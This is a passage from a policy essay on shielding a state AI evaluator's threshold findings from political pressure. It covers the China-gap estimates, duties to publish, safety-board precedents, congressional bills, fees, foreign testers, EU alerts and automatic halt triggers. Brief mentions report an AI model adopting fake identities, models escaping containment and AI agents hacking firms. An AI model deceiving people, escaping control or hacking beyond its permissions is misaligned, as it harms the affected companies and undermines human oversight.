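A hypothetical example shows how demanding this condition is. Suppose the American model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it runs now and a 1% chance after six months of work, so a waiver adds 4 percentage points of risk. The Chinese model has a 10% chance, which the Americans could cut to 5% if they used their lead well. If the rival really is three months behind, the waiver removes 5 points of risk and adds 4, so it is just worthwhile.

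But if the rival is actually eight months behind, the company can finish its repairs and still be first, so the waiver only raises the danger by 4 points. If q is the probability that the three-month estimate is right, the waiver reduces the overall danger only when 5q is greater than 4, so the politician must be more than 80% sure of the estimate. Repairs as short as Anthropic's six-week delay would not justify a waiver even if the estimate were certain, because the company would keep half of its lead.

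Someone who thinks Chinese leadership in AI would be almost as bad as a catastrophe (an e close to 1 in the race model) would see a further benefit in the waiver. Voters can reasonably dispute that political judgment, so it belongs in the politician's published reasons.

### Measuring the gap with China

Good-faith estimates of how far China lags in AI can differ by months. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish its evaluations of China's leading models. In November 2025, CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model yet, but still behind the leading American ones. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months, while DeepSeek's own test results implied a gap of about two.

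CAISI used a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks, then used the estimates to find when an American model had first reached DeepSeek's level. The closest match was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen, its model looked about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

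The two estimates differ mainly because they rely on different tests. DeepSeek's model scored 97% on one mathematics competition, against 100% for OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. On a private CAISI test of converting programs from one programming language to another, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on. Even so, an official who wanted a waiver could honestly cite DeepSeek's figures.

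An overall average may also be the wrong measure. If the American model crossed a threshold for cyberattack, the gap in hacking ability would matter more than the gap in mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of CAISI's hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI's eight-month estimate is also based on models that companies had already released. An unreleased model that had just crossed a pause threshold could be considerably further ahead.

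Officials can slant an estimate of a rival in either direction, as they could during the Cold War. An official defending a waiver needs China to look close, while one who wants credit for American leadership wants it to look far behind. CAISI's published estimate was inconvenient for anyone seeking a waiver, which is mildly reassuring about its reliability. But the administration reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports in June 2026, so an official who now said China was three months behind could be relying on an estimate that nobody outside the government could check.

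## Compulsory publication and reports to the legislature

An unpublished threshold finding is as hard to check as an unpublished estimate of China's progress. Congress could require the evaluator to publish its findings, or send them to named committees, by a fixed date. This would give the evaluator no power over the developer, but officials could no longer keep a finding secret simply by doing nothing. They would have to miss a deadline that reporters and opposition politicians were watching, or get the law changed.

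A dated finding also protects the people who wrote it. In 1988, after a fire in the hold of an American Airlines jet, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, recommended smoke detectors and extinguishers in holds of that kind. The FAA decided they were not worth the cost. In May 1996 a fire in such a hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The NTSB named the FAA's failure to require the equipment as one of the causes, and the FAA made it compulsory in 1998. Everyone could see that the NTSB had given the warning before the crash and that the FAA had rejected it.

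### A board that the Energy Secretary must answer

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to oversee safety at the plants that build and maintain American nuclear weapons. The board can't fine anyone or close a plant. It advises the Energy Department, which runs the plants and needs them to keep producing, so the board is in much the same position as an evaluator judging a national champion.

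The procedure in the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) has five steps.

1. The board sends the Energy Secretary a draft recommendation with its data, and the Secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The board sends the final recommendation and promptly publishes it, along with any related letters from the Secretary.
3. The Secretary has 45 days, or up to 90 if the board agrees, to accept or reject each part in a published reply.
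4. If the Secretary rejects anything, the board repeats or revises its recommendation. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and report them to six congressional committees.
5. If the Secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to produce a plan and a year to carry it out, and must explain longer delays to Congress.

When the board sees an "imminent or severe threat", it also sends its recommendation to the president, who decides instead of the Secretary. The board publishes the recommendation once the president has received it, and the president must give the committees his reasons. A threshold finding could follow the same route. A Secretary who thinks a safety measure would delay weapons production must also report that to the president and Congress.

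Congress added the draft stage in 2013. It resembles the German motor authority's practice of showing drafts to carmakers, except that the public should be able to read the Secretary's response.

Energy secretaries have accepted nearly all of the board's recommendations. They have occasionally refused, as in 2019, when the board repeated its advice on the handling of radioactive tritium at a plant in South Carolina after the secretary rejected it. The acceptance rate somewhat overstates how well the system works, because the board can avoid making recommendations it expects the secretary to reject. It must also consider whether a measure is technically and economically feasible, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *About Board Recommendations*.

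The department has tried to limit what the board can find out. Defense Daily's *Federal Safety Board Details Fears of Lost Access at Nuclear Weapons Sites* describes a 2018 order that sharply restricted the board's access to the contractors who operate the plants. Congress responded in 2019 by requiring that the board have "prompt and unfettered access".

The same 2019 law stopped most members from staying on after their terms ended, which made the board easier to disable. The board needs three of its five members for a quorum, which it lost in February 2025 when Joyce Connery retired, according to Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 36 No. 38*. By that August only two seats were filled, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Another term ended in October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member.

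The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the board would be able to offer only "nonbinding advice". Its recommendations had never been binding either, but the Secretary had to answer them in public, and advice requires no answer. A letter about government shutdowns, Lee (2026), *FY26 Shutdown Impact and Lessons Learned*, accordingly "advises" the department. The board's staff are still at work and can demand reports from the department, under powers described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. But a president had effectively suspended the Secretary's duty to reply by leaving seats empty. An AI evaluator's duty to publish should therefore not depend on a quorum.

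### Accident investigators and slow replies

The NTSB has no power to regulate either. When it sends the Transportation Secretary a recommendation, the department has 90 days to reply in writing, stating whether it will carry out all, some or none of the recommendation. The department must give a timetable or its reasons for refusing, make the reply public, and report to Congress each year on the most important recommendations. The NTSB also sends recommendations to airlines, manufacturers and states, and publicly grades their responses.

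Recipients have acted on more than four in five of the NTSB's recommendations, though some took decades. It first called for automatic systems to stop trains after a fatal collision in Connecticut in 1969. Congress made them compulsory on many lines in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020. A government with a duty to reply has to explain itself, but it can keep giving the same explanation for a long time.

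The NTSB also benefits from investigating after a disaster, when the public is paying attention and there is wreckage to support its findings. An AI evaluator warning about a model that has not yet hurt anyone would be in a position more like the nuclear board's.

### The National Climate Assessment

The National Climate Assessment often tells a president that a central policy is wrong, which neither safety board usually does. A 1990 law requires the government to send the president and Congress a scientific report on climate change and its effects at least every four years.

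The law worked fairly well against two reluctant administrations. President George W. Bush's administration missed the deadline for the second assessment. Environmental groups sued, and in 2007 a federal judge ordered the government to produce it by May 2008, which it did. President Trump's first administration published the fourth assessment in November 2018, on the day after Thanksgiving, when few Americans follow the news. Trump said he didn't believe its economic findings, but they were already public.

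In April 2025, Trump's second administration dismissed the nearly 400 people working on the sixth National Climate Assessment, saying it was reconsidering the report's scope. At the end of June, the website that held all the earlier assessments went offline. NASA first said it would host them, but later said it had no legal obligation to do so because the government had met its duty by presenting them to Congress. Copies survive in other archives.

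None of this clearly broke the 1990 law when it happened. The fifth assessment came out in November 2023, so the next was not due until late 2027. The law doesn't specify who writes the assessments, and it predates the web. Officials could appoint more agreeable authors and still meet the deadline.

A law on threshold findings would need a much shorter deadline, counted in days from the end of testing, and the people who ran the tests would have to sign the result. Congress should receive its own copy to publish. Outside scientists could replace part of the climate assessment, and two American scientific societies offered to publish some of the research, but nobody outside could do the same for tests on an unreleased AI model.

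### The jobs report of August 2025

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the American economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the numbers were "rigged". Large revisions are normal when employers answer surveys late, and the commissioner does not compile the figures.

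The bureau kept to its publication schedule after her dismissal. On 5 September it reported 22,000 new jobs for August and revised its June figure to a loss, the first since 2020. Four days later it estimated that the economy had created 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March than previously reported. The bureau announces its release dates long in advance, and traders wait for the figures, so cancelling a report would have caused an uproar.

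This is good evidence that fixed release dates can keep bad news coming out after a dismissal. It is also evidence that publication can get an official fired, since Trump had no reason to fire McEntarfer until the report came out. An AI evaluator's findings would be easier to manipulate than the jobs figures, which many career staff calculate from large surveys by a set method. A new director could soften a threshold finding by changing only a few words.

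A duty to publish cannot produce evidence that nobody gathered. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics had no unemployment rate to publish for October 2025 because the government shutdown prevented that month's household survey. A ministry could deliberately create a similar gap by ending funding for an AI evaluator's tests.

### Trying to extract the American testing framework

CAISI has no such calendar, and officials could stop its public assessments in June 2026 without breaking any law. People have had to ask how the government now tests AI models.

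Budd, a senator from the president's own party, the Republicans, asked the White House that month to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that outside researchers build on it. On 3 August five Democratic senators sent nine questions to six senior officials and gave them 30 days to answer. They asked who decides that a model is too risky, how the government tells an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and what record it keeps of changes that it informally tells a developer to make. Officials do not have to answer a letter from individual senators, but a committee can issue a subpoena if its majority agrees.

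The same day, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary testing framework was finished. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The public could not read the framework, but Fortune (2026) cites a Politico report that three of the firms under test, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July.

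On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. The group sued on 1 September and told a court in Washington that two of the agencies had not acknowledged the request by the end of August (Protect Democracy, 2026). It said it wanted only the framework's text, the terms, the participants, and how officials decide who gets access, not the classified tests or the threshold that triggers them.

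*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from left and right then wrote to Trump. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which helped lead the effort, accepted that the government might need to withhold some passages. The signatories also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller developers.

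The White House science office responded quickly to the lawsuit, releasing 132 pages in mid-September, almost all of them blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces some of them. The two sides reached an agreement that month, as The Information reports, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list it supplied:

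- a seven-page framework dated 31 July, which the government withheld partly on national security grounds;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which it cited as the record of its legal authority and withheld as confidential advice;
- 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before release, which it withheld partly to protect confidential customer lists.

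The case for secrecy is strongest for the customer lists and weakest for the framework, which an official described as unclassified in August. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. Perhaps officials classified the framework later, or the official who spoke in August was wrong. The government also claimed that it could not release any part of the framework. A judge may disagree, but no ruling was known by early November.

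Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reports that two senators asked in October whether the industry had influenced the framework. A week later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed further unknowns, including whether developers are still allowed to share models with foreign governments. If they are not, the British institute could lose its access too.

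A freedom of information request is a poor substitute for a duty to publish, because the requester has to guess which documents exist, the agency decides what to withhold, and a lawsuit can take longer than an AI model stays in use. If a statute had specified the document and its publication date, Protect Democracy would not have needed to argue about most of these issues.

### What a published finding would tell an attacker

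The officials who stopped CAISI's reports were right that details of a dangerous capability help attackers. The nuclear board's law deals with this problem by exempting classified information from publication. The exemption does not cover reports to the congressional committees, so a Secretary who rejects a classified recommendation still has to explain why to Congress. But the Secretary's orders can block the publication of some unclassified nuclear information, which gives the department a say in what the board, its critic, may publish.

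The simplest design for an AI evaluator is to publish only the verdict: the model's name, the date, the threshold and its exact definition, and whether the model crossed it. The definition must be included because a narrow one can mislead readers, as with the 2007 Iran estimate. A verdict reveals no methods, but foreign spies can learn from it which model is worth stealing. They will probably find out anyway if the government halts the model, since customers and investors would notice. The evaluator could delay the verdict briefly while the company secures the model.

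A verdict published without its evidence is hard for outsiders to check, which would make it fairly easy to fabricate a finding against a disfavoured firm. The company should therefore receive the full evidence and a chance to answer it. This doesn't help when the verdict favours a national champion, because the company has no reason to complain.

Congress could have the evaluator send the evidence to a committee in a classified annex, which is what the five senators offered to accept. Committee staff with security clearances could then compare the verdict with the test results. But past experience suggests that members may not read secret reports. Every senator could read the full 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, including the dissents, before voting on the war, but The Washington Post later reported that no more than six had read past the summary. Those who do read such material cannot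 tell the public what it contains. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be "stunned" to learn how the government secretly interpreted a surveillance law, but he could not explain why. Most Americans found out only from Edward Snowden's leaks two years later.

A classified annex is most useful alongside a public verdict. If the two disagreed, a legislator could at least say so without describing the evidence, provided the law allowed it. The evaluator should write both the annex and the verdict. In 2002, the public version of the US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons programs left out many of the doubts in the classified version.

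The evaluator could also publish the evidence after a delay, as security researchers already do with software flaws. Google's Project Zero, for example, generally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. This works well for findings about hacking, because engineers can repair the systems that the model broke into. It works badly for biology, because there is no equivalent repair for the human body and a recipe for a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. In either case, publication should follow automatically on a set date unless someone gives written reasons for an extension, because otherwise the delay will probably become permanent.

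For most findings, the best approach is probably to publish a verdict within days, give the legislative committees an annex at the same time, and publish the evidence on hacking a few months later. Evidence on biological weapons could stay in the annex.

### Whether publication makes an evaluator timid

In the worked example, publication raised M, the cost of a miss, which lowered the institute's bar for declaring a crossing from 83% to 50%. The example left F, the cost of a false alarm, at 10, but McEntarfer's dismissal suggests that publicity can raise F too. If F doubled to 20, the bar would be 67%. If F rose to 50, the bar would return to 83%, cancelling the effect of publication. Publication and protection from dismissal therefore depend on each other more than the original figures implied.

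The nuclear board's record fits this worry but doesn't prove it. The board issued about 30 formal recommendations in its first five years and only about half a dozen in the decade after 2013. It may have become wary of public fights with the department. But many of the worst old plants had also closed, and the board does much of its work through technical letters.

The Federal Reserve provides better evidence. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, it agreed to publish transcripts of its interest rate meetings after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members voiced less disagreement in meetings afterwards. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later found that inexperienced members conformed more but also came better prepared. They judged that the better preparation outweighed the conformity. An AI institute could try to encourage the same preparation without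 most of the conformity by publishing its results and signed dissents but not its internal discussions. An independent investigator could still read records of the discussions if someone complained.

A frightened evaluator might also avoid publication by never reaching a finding. If the law required publication only when the evaluator declared that a model had crossed a threshold, staff could call a result preliminary, or brief the minister in person and write nothing down. The evaluator should therefore have to announce every completed assessment, whether the answer is "crossed", "not crossed" or "cannot rule it out". Many would choose "cannot rule it out" to stay out of trouble. They would have less reason to do so if that answer automatically restricted the model's use until further tests settled the matter.

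## Other proposals for protecting a state evaluator

A duty to publish does little good if the evaluator has no money for tests, and American law doesn't guarantee CAISI a budget or a list of duties. Two bills in Congress would provide both for a few years. Other proposals would charge developers for the evaluator's work, bring in a second tester, or have a test score trigger a halt automatically.

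### Two bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, would write CAISI's testing work into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte also produced a much broader draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

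| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Money authorised | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees |
| CAISI's powers | Voluntary testing, with no regulatory authority | Also licenses private auditors and refers cases to the Attorney General |
| What CAISI publishes | Evaluations, if the director chooses | Summaries of audit findings, with redactions |
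| Expiry | Five years after it becomes law | Three years after it becomes law |
| Progress | Through committee in June 2026 | Not yet introduced in July 2026 |

Under either bill, a Commerce Secretary could no longer rewrite CAISI's duties by announcement, as Lutnick did in 2025. Both bills would also entitle CAISI's director to take part in any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. These rights might have given CAISI more say over Anthropic's models in June 2026.

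Other kinds of pressure would remain possible. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and neither bill limits the director's dismissal. Under the committee's bill, the director "may" publish evaluations, so officials could pause the reports again without breaking the law. Congress would also have to appropriate the money every year, since authorising funding does not provide it.

The $20 million is double CAISI's 2026 appropriation but about a quarter of the British institute's budget. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer reports that House rules keep such a bill under a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

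One clause in both bills could matter more than the money. If a developer voluntarily gives CAISI information, CAISI could not publish it without the developer's consent, and no government body could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. This should encourage developers to cooperate, and it would prevent officials from using a disfavoured company's own disclosures against it. But if CAISI tested an unreleased model and found that it had crossed a pause threshold, the developer could argue that the result came from information it supplied, so the government could neither publish the result nor base a halt order on it. The bills do not settle whether a test result counts as the developer's information.

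The broader draft would require developers to hire licensed auditors, but Transformer reports that developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. The auditors would judge whether a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its risk of catastrophe. The draft defines catastrophe with the same figures as Anthropic's proposal to Congress. An auditor could count a lead over China as a benefit, so the auditor's judgment would be nearly the opposite of a finding that ignores rivals.

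The draft does have one strong protection against a federal government that wants to shield a developer. State attorneys general could sue a company that broke its reporting duties, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In exchange, the draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Transformer reports that the override lost the draft the support of most Democrats and nearly ended its chances in the current Congress.

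The committee's bill has probably stalled too. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action after the June vote. In *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Irwin (2026) expected little from Congress before the end of the year, except perhaps AI provisions attached to the annual defence bill. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but to enact a bill they would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

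### Moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with reporting that a leading company's product is dangerous. Some members of Congress have therefore discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer. The committee's bill only allows the Commerce Secretary to study a move within the department.

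Each of the other departments that could house CAISI has its own stake in AI. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the War Department is in a dispute with Anthropic. Moving CAISI also would not reduce pressure from the White House, reportedly the source of most of the pressure on it in 2026, because the president can dismiss any of these secretaries.

Removing a duty to promote an industry can also achieve less than its supporters hope. After the ValuJet crash in 1996, Congress ended the FAA's legal duty to promote aviation, but in 2019 the FAA still grounded the 737 MAX later than the Chinese and European authorities did.

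### A levy on developers

Under the broader draft, CAISI could charge fees to its licensed auditors and to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account, and CAISI could spend them without an appropriation from Congress. This would make it much harder to punish an unwelcome finding with a budget cut. The fees could not exceed CAISI's costs, and CAISI would have to set them through public rulemaking, so an official could not easily raise them for one company or waive them for another.

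If AI developers funded CAISI, it could come to depend on the companies it judges. If five developers split a $100 million budget equally, each would provide a fifth of it. The US Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, got 12% to 15% of its revenue from Washington Mutual. It was notoriously lenient with the bank, which collapsed in 2008. But an AI developer would have less leverage over CAISI because, unlike a savings bank, it could not switch to another regulator and take its fees with it.

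Developers would have more influence when the fees came up for renewal. The draft expires after three years, and the companies could lobby for weaker terms in return for continuing to pay. The FDA's drug fees work similarly. Congress renews them every five years, after the agency negotiates the terms with the industry, including deadlines for reviewing drugs. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, although FDA staff disputed the analysis. A permanent levy without negotiated deadlines would avoid much of this.

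IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests that Congress create a foundation to help NIST recruit staff and partner with industry. Voluntary contributions to such a foundation would be riskier than a levy because a company could stop paying after a finding it dislikes.

### Separating the standard from the test

Under the executive order of June 2026, the director of the NSA sets the cyber threshold for early government testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as also letting the director decide which models meet that threshold, which would leave nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. The paper proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and centres at MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University.

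These centres already have secure buildings and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their government contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for government use. An official who wanted to spare a national champion would have to contradict another institution's written assessment.

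The main weakness is that the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would choose and pay the assessors. A centre that needs its next contract might hesitate to contradict the NSA, or to clear Anthropic while the Pentagon is fighting the company in court. The design would be stronger if another department sponsored the centre and Congress received the assessment at the same time as the NSA.

The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing "trusted partners". Officials would then find it harder to reward friendly firms with early access or withhold it from others.

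### A second tester in an allied country

A foreign institute does not answer to the American president, so it could report a danger that CAISI had kept quiet about. Britain's AI Security Institute already reports some dangers in American models. Irwin mentions one report that described an Anthropic model adopting "multiple fake identities". The committee's bill would let CAISI share information with similar institutes abroad, except those in adversary countries.

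A rough calculation shows how much a second tester could add. Suppose an American model has crossed a threshold, and CAISI, under pressure, has a 20% chance of saying so in public, while the British institute has a 70% chance. If the two act independently, the chance that at least one reports the crossing is 1 − 0.8 × 0.3, or 76%. If Washington can silence the British institute half the time, the chance falls to 48%. A second tester also makes a false alarm more likely. If each institute wrongly reports a safe model 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is almost 10%.

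Washington has several ways to pressure an ally. The British institute tests American models only because developers let it, and the US government could discourage them from doing so. The Next Web reports that the EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed. Allies also want to keep using the models, as they showed in June 2026.

A foreign tester could still influence CAISI without publishing anything first. CAISI's staff would know that someone else might expose an overly lenient finding, so they would have more to lose by missing a problem, as they would under compulsory publication. This would require both governments to agree in advance that each institute can publish its own verdict, and developers to give both institutes the same version of the model.

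### The EU's scientific panel and its alerts

The European Union's AI Act lets a scientific panel of experts from outside the EU's staff send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for these alerts.

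1. More than half the members vote for an alert, which must give the facts and the reasons for concern.
2. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, has two weeks to decide what to do. The two weeks do not start until the alert is complete, and the office can ask for more information.
3. The office can then start to use the Commission's powers to demand documents, evaluate the model or require the company to act. It must first inform a board of national representatives.
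4. If it decides to do nothing, it closes the alert.

No country can have more than three of its nationals on the panel, so a government could not control the vote to protect its own company. Members cannot work for AI developers or take instructions from anyone. The regulation lets the Commission dismiss them for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality, but not for an unwelcome opinion. However, the Commission could decline to renew their two-year terms.

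The panel is weaker once it has voted. The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information from a developer, but not when it closes an alert. The regulation's publication requirement covers the panel's opinions and recommendations but does not mention alerts. The regulation also lets the Commission withhold opinions that would reveal trade secrets or the "strategic interests of the Union", an exception that could easily cover a European champion. The Commission could fix much of this by publishing each alert with a reply that explains its reasons, as American law requires for the nuclear safety board's recommendations.

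The Commission has not announced any alert so far. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on alerts in the year before its full powers began in August 2026. But it appointed the panel only two months before those powers began. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (European Commission, 25 November) describes a more modest role, in which the panel contributed questions that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment.

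### Would the Commission act against a European developer?

In early December, the Commission was close to opening formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other firms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could start that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. Some lawyers dispute that the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

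The investigations would show that the Commission is willing to confront powerful foreign companies despite some risk of retaliation. In July, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion. The investigations would be much weaker evidence of how the Commission would treat a European developer, because it also promotes European AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has a special envoy for industrial AI and is preparing an industrial AI strategy. The AI Office also does "innovation work" alongside enforcement.

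European governments have already tried to protect their developers. In late 2023 France, home to Mistral, and Germany, home to Aleph Alpha, joined Italy in arguing that companies making general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The EU AI Act imposed binding rules anyway, but a future case against Mistral would probably bring similar lobbying.

The best evidence that the Commission could resist political pressure is its 2019 competition decision to block a merger between the train businesses of Germany's Siemens and France's Alstom. Both governments wanted a European champion to compete with a much larger Chinese company. However, competition officials can rely on decades of court rulings and have no duty to promote the companies they judge. The Commission's slow response to the diesel scandal is a less encouraging precedent.

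The Commission would therefore probably act against a European developer, but more slowly than against an American one. It is still likely to be tougher than the developer's own government, because most of the EU's 27 countries have no leading AI company to protect. This is untested, because no European model has yet approached the capabilities of the best American ones. Until one does, researchers could compare how long the AI Office takes to handle similar incidents at European and American companies.

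### Automatic triggers

A government could try to remove the evaluator's discretion by halting any model that reaches a preset score, unless a named official overrides the halt. An official who wanted the model to run would then have to act openly, as with the public waiver. The evaluator would also have less to fear, because it could tell an angry minister that the law had left it no choice.

Existing triggers have milder consequences. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk, and this presumption brings extra duties to assess and reduce that risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. Operations are fairly easy to count, but the count is a poor guide to what a model can do, while a test score measures dangerous capabilities more directly but is much easier to manipulate.

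Suppose a law halts any model that solves at least half the tasks in a hacking test, and a new model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. If testers allow one attempt per task, the model will score about 30% and keep running. If they allow two, it will score about 51% and the law will halt it. An official could therefore protect the developer without altering the result, by setting a limit on attempts that looks like a technical choice.

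The same is true of decisions about which tasks to include, what tools to give the model and when to stop testing. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, notes that developers now make many of these choices themselves and do not have to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public classification of the choices but would not dictate how developers make them. For an automatic trigger, the law would need to go further and fix the choices before testing begins.

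Congress has tried an automatic trigger on its own budget. The 1985 law at issue in *Bowsher v. Synar* set falling deficit targets and required spending cuts if the government was forecast to miss them. Administrations produced optimistic forecasts, and Congress relaxed the targets in 1987. It replaced the system in 1990, when the required cuts would have reduced many programmes by about a third. The deficit that year was more than twice the target. Congress had to change the law publicly to loosen the trigger, whereas stopping CAISI's reports required no public change in the law.

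An AI trigger would also need regular updates, because models soon master old tests and developers may train on them. Each update would give a national champion's supporters another chance to choose an easier test. Officials could also use a trigger against a disfavoured company by testing only the field in which its models are strongest. Drawing tasks at random from a large secret pool that several institutes contribute to would make both kinds of manipulation harder, but someone would still have to choose the score that sets off the trigger.
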